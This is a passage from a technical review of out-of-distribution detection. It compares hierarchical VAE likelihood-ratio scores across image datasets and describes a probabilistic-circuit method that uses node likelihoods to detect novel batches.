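The reproduction gave mixed results on grey-scale images. Havtorn and colleagues' layout, retrained on clothing, detected MNIST digits with an AUROC of 91.7 ± 2.0%, and the best of the nine layouts reached 94.8%, both below the original 98.6%. On Japanese characters, the retrained model scored 98.7%, slightly better than the original 97.4%. Williamson and colleagues used $k=2$ throughout, whereas the original result on digits used $k=1$, and they also used a different output distribution for the pixels. Either change could explain the lower scores on digits.

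### Faces, flowers and scenes

House numbers became the standard test because likelihood fails badly on them, but success on them may not carry over to other photographs. Li and colleagues tested models trained on CIFAR-10 on four other collections of novel images, including two of faces (CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild). The table shows AUROCs with the adaptive score for four three-level models. The last column is the share of CIFAR-10 photographs that the informative model wrongly flags at the threshold that catches 80% of the novel images.

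| Novel images | Plain | Top-down | BIVA | Informative | False alarms, informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 42.5% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 83.0% | 29% |
| CelebA faces | 39.8% | 53.1% | 70.5% | 72.1% | 49% |
| Flower102 | 45.2% | 56.5% | 61.9% | 63.4% | 71% |
| Places365 scenes | 40.1% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 63.3% | 63% |

The informative model did much better on house numbers, with an AUROC of 92.6% and 11% false alarms. Its 71% false alarm rate on flowers is only a little better than random, since random flagging that caught 80% of the novel images would also flag 80% of the familiar ones.

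CIFAR-10 contains no people, flowers or landscapes, so pictures of them are as foreign to it in content as house numbers are. A score that depended mainly on content should detect both about equally well. But house numbers are also unusually smooth, and the weights in the adaptive score favour smooth novel images, which may explain some of the success on house numbers.

The plain model performs below chance on all four collections. The informative loss evidently fixes this, since both models have the same network structure. But the informative model beats BIVA by only 1.5 to 3.2 points on three of the collections and by 7.8 on Labeled Faces in the Wild. The smaller gains are weak evidence of an improvement, given the spread that Williamson and colleagues found between training runs.

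The two groups report very different results on CelebA. For a plain three-level model, Li and colleagues give 39.8%, while Williamson and colleagues give 93.1 ± 1.4% with the same nominal level sizes. They also disagree about which dataset is harder. Li and colleagues find house numbers easy and celebrity faces hard, but Williamson and colleagues find the faces easier in eight of the nine layouts, including those that fail completely on house numbers.

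The repeated runs differ too little for chance in training to explain a difference of 53 points. One obvious possible cause is the score, since one group used the adaptive sum and the other the ratio at $k=2$, although the adaptive sum did reach 70.5% on faces with BIVA. Training length may also matter, as the second group made 2,000 passes through the data instead of 1,000. A third possible cause is how each group prepared the photographs, because CelebA images are much larger than 32×32 pixels, and the method of cropping and shrinking them changes their local statistics. Xiao and colleagues had earlier got 71.4% on the same collection with a single-level VAE and likelihood regret, which falls between the two results.

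Until someone resolves this, we cannot tell from the published figures how well upper-level scores work on ordinary photographs. One novel collection is not enough to judge by, because a model can appear nearly perfect or worse than chance depending on which figures one reads.

### When the correction makes things worse

Likelihood fails in only one direction, and correcting that failure can worsen detection in the other. Havtorn and colleagues ran several of their tests with the familiar and novel collections swapped. The table compares the ordinary ELBO with the ratio at its best level, so the selection described above favors the ratio.

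| Trained on | Novel images | ELBO | Best ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 8.3% | 81.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.2% | 93.9% |
| Clothing | Digits | 26.8% | 98.6% |
| Digits | Clothing | 100% | 99.9% |
| Digits | Toys, inverted | 100% | 98.5% |
| Digits | Omniglot, inverted | 86.2% | 94.4% |

The largest loss is on the model trained on house numbers. Its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 photographs falls by about five points, and at the threshold that catches 80% of them, the share of house numbers wrongly flagged rises thirteenfold, from 0.4% to 5.2%. Some loss is expected here because the ratio cancels a likelihood that already worked.

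The best level also changed, from $k=2$ for the CIFAR-10 model to $k=1$ for the SVHN model. Using $k=2$ for the SVHN model would give at most 93.9%, and probably a good deal less, since the AUROC of the plain bound $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$ drops from 98.8% at $k=1$ to 74.6% at $k=2$.

For an operator who doesn't know what kind of image will turn up, losing five points in one direction to gain more than seventy in the other is still sensible. But this depends on choosing the level and layout well. When Williamson and colleagues retrained the layout of Havtorn and colleagues on MNIST digits and scored it at $k=2$, it detected clothing with an AUROC of only 89.2 ± 8.8%. The original model had reached 100% with the ELBO alone. Their best layout for digits brought the ratio's AUROC back to 99.9%.

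An operator could flag an image when either the ELBO or the ratio is unusual. This would use the evidence from both, but it would add a test to the rule for choosing levels, so each test would be allowed fewer false alarms.

The subtraction is also not always the step that helps. On the clothing model, the plain bound $\mathcal{L}^{>2}$ already detected notMNIST letters, Omniglot characters and toys with AUROCs of 99.7% or more, and the ratio could add nothing to that. On the inverted toys, the plain bound $\mathcal{L}^{>1}$ reached 99.7% while the ratio reached 94.1%. The subtraction earned its place on three collections:

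| Novel images (clothing model) | $\mathcal{L}^{>2}$ | Best ratio |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 71.2% | 98.6% |
| Japanese characters | 84.4% | 97.4% |
| Omniglot, inverted | 55.7% | 95.4% |

Discarding the likelihood can help even when the images contain no novel objects. As a control, Havtorn and colleagues compared the training and test images of SVHN under the model trained on SVHN. Identical distributions would give 50%. The ELBO gave 59.9%, which suggests that the two sets differ slightly, while the ratio gave 48.9%. If the difference lies in something like image quality, ignoring it would suit a system that reads house numbers but not one that monitors a camera.

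### Level-wise likelihoods in another kind of model

Probabilistic circuits also have levels, like hierarchical VAEs and flows. A circuit builds a distribution over many variables from smaller distributions. Its input nodes are distributions over single variables, its sum nodes mix distributions over the same variables, and its product nodes multiply distributions over separate groups of variables. Every node is a distribution over some subset of the variables, and the root covers them all, so one pass through the circuit gives the likelihood of many parts of an input as well as the whole.

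In August 2026, Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used these partial likelihoods to detect novelty. They list the likelihoods at $m$ chosen nodes in a vector,

$$\mathbf{L}(x) = \left(p_{n_1}(x_{S_1}), \dots, p_{n_m}(x_{S_m})\right)$$

where $S_i$ is the group of variables that node $n_i$ covers. They then average the vector over a batch of $T$ inputs and measure how far the average is from $\mu_P$, the value expected under the model:

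$$\Delta_T = \left\| \mu_P - \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{L}(x^{(t)}) \right\|_2$$

A circuit with the right structure allows an exact calculation of $\mu_P$ and of the covariance $\Sigma_P$ of the vector. The threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate $\alpha$ follows from these, so the operator needs no held-out familiar data:

$$\tau_\alpha \approx \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_P)}{T} + \frac{z_{1-\alpha}}{T}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_P^2)}}$$

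Here $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the value that a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability $\alpha$. The threshold shrinks as the batch grows because random variation averages out, while a real difference between the distributions stays the same size.

In the experiments, one class of a dataset was familiar and each of the others was novel in turn, so the novel inputs came from the same source and differed only in class. The table gives the share of novel batches detected at a target false-alarm rate of 5%, for five tabular datasets and for MNIST digits reduced to 7×7 black-and-white pixels. The typicality score measures how far a batch's average likelihood is from its usual value.

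| Data and batch size | Node likelihoods | Likelihood of the whole | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, 1 input | 4.0% | 9.0% | 11.9% |
| Tables, 10 inputs | 71.6% | 27.6% | 35.2% |
| Tables, 100 inputs | 98.7% | 54.2% | 60.8% |
| Digits, 1 input | 41.9% | 49.8% | 62.4% |
| Digits, 10 inputs | 99.7% | 90.5% | 94.4% |
| Digits, 100 inputs | 100% | 97.7% | 98.0% |

For a single input, the node likelihoods do worse than the plain likelihood of the whole input. On the tables they detect fewer novel inputs than random flagging at the target rate would. With ten inputs they do far better than both likelihood scores. The method closest to them in performance is a standard kernel test for whether two samples come from the same distribution, which reached 68.1% on the tables and 96.2% on the digits.

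The comparison with the VAE scores is loose. A node's level in a circuit reflects how many variables it covers, which may be unrelated to how abstract its content is. Bhumika K and colleagues also keep the lowest level, which the VAE scores discard. In their tests of different node sets, input and sum nodes together worked best, and adding the product nodes cut detection on the tables at ten inputs from 36.9% to 17.7%. The main results give 71.6% for what should be the same set of input and sum nodes, so the size of this effect is uncertain. They chose the set by comparing detection rates on the novel classes, so the selection problem applies here too.

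The gain from batches also depends on every input coming from the same source. If only a fraction $f$ of the batch is novel, the average moves by only $f$ times as much, and the batch has to be roughly $1/f^2$ times as large to show the difference as clearly. If one image in ten is novel, the batch needs about a hundred times as many images. The level-$k$ ratio avoids this problem because it scores each image separately.

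Larger batches also cause more false alarms, because they reveal the model's own errors. On held-out familiar digits at 7×7 pixels, the false-alarm rate rose from 7.8% with ten images to 17.8% with a thousand. At the full 28×28 resolution, where the circuit fits the images less well, the rate reached 82.3% with a thousand.
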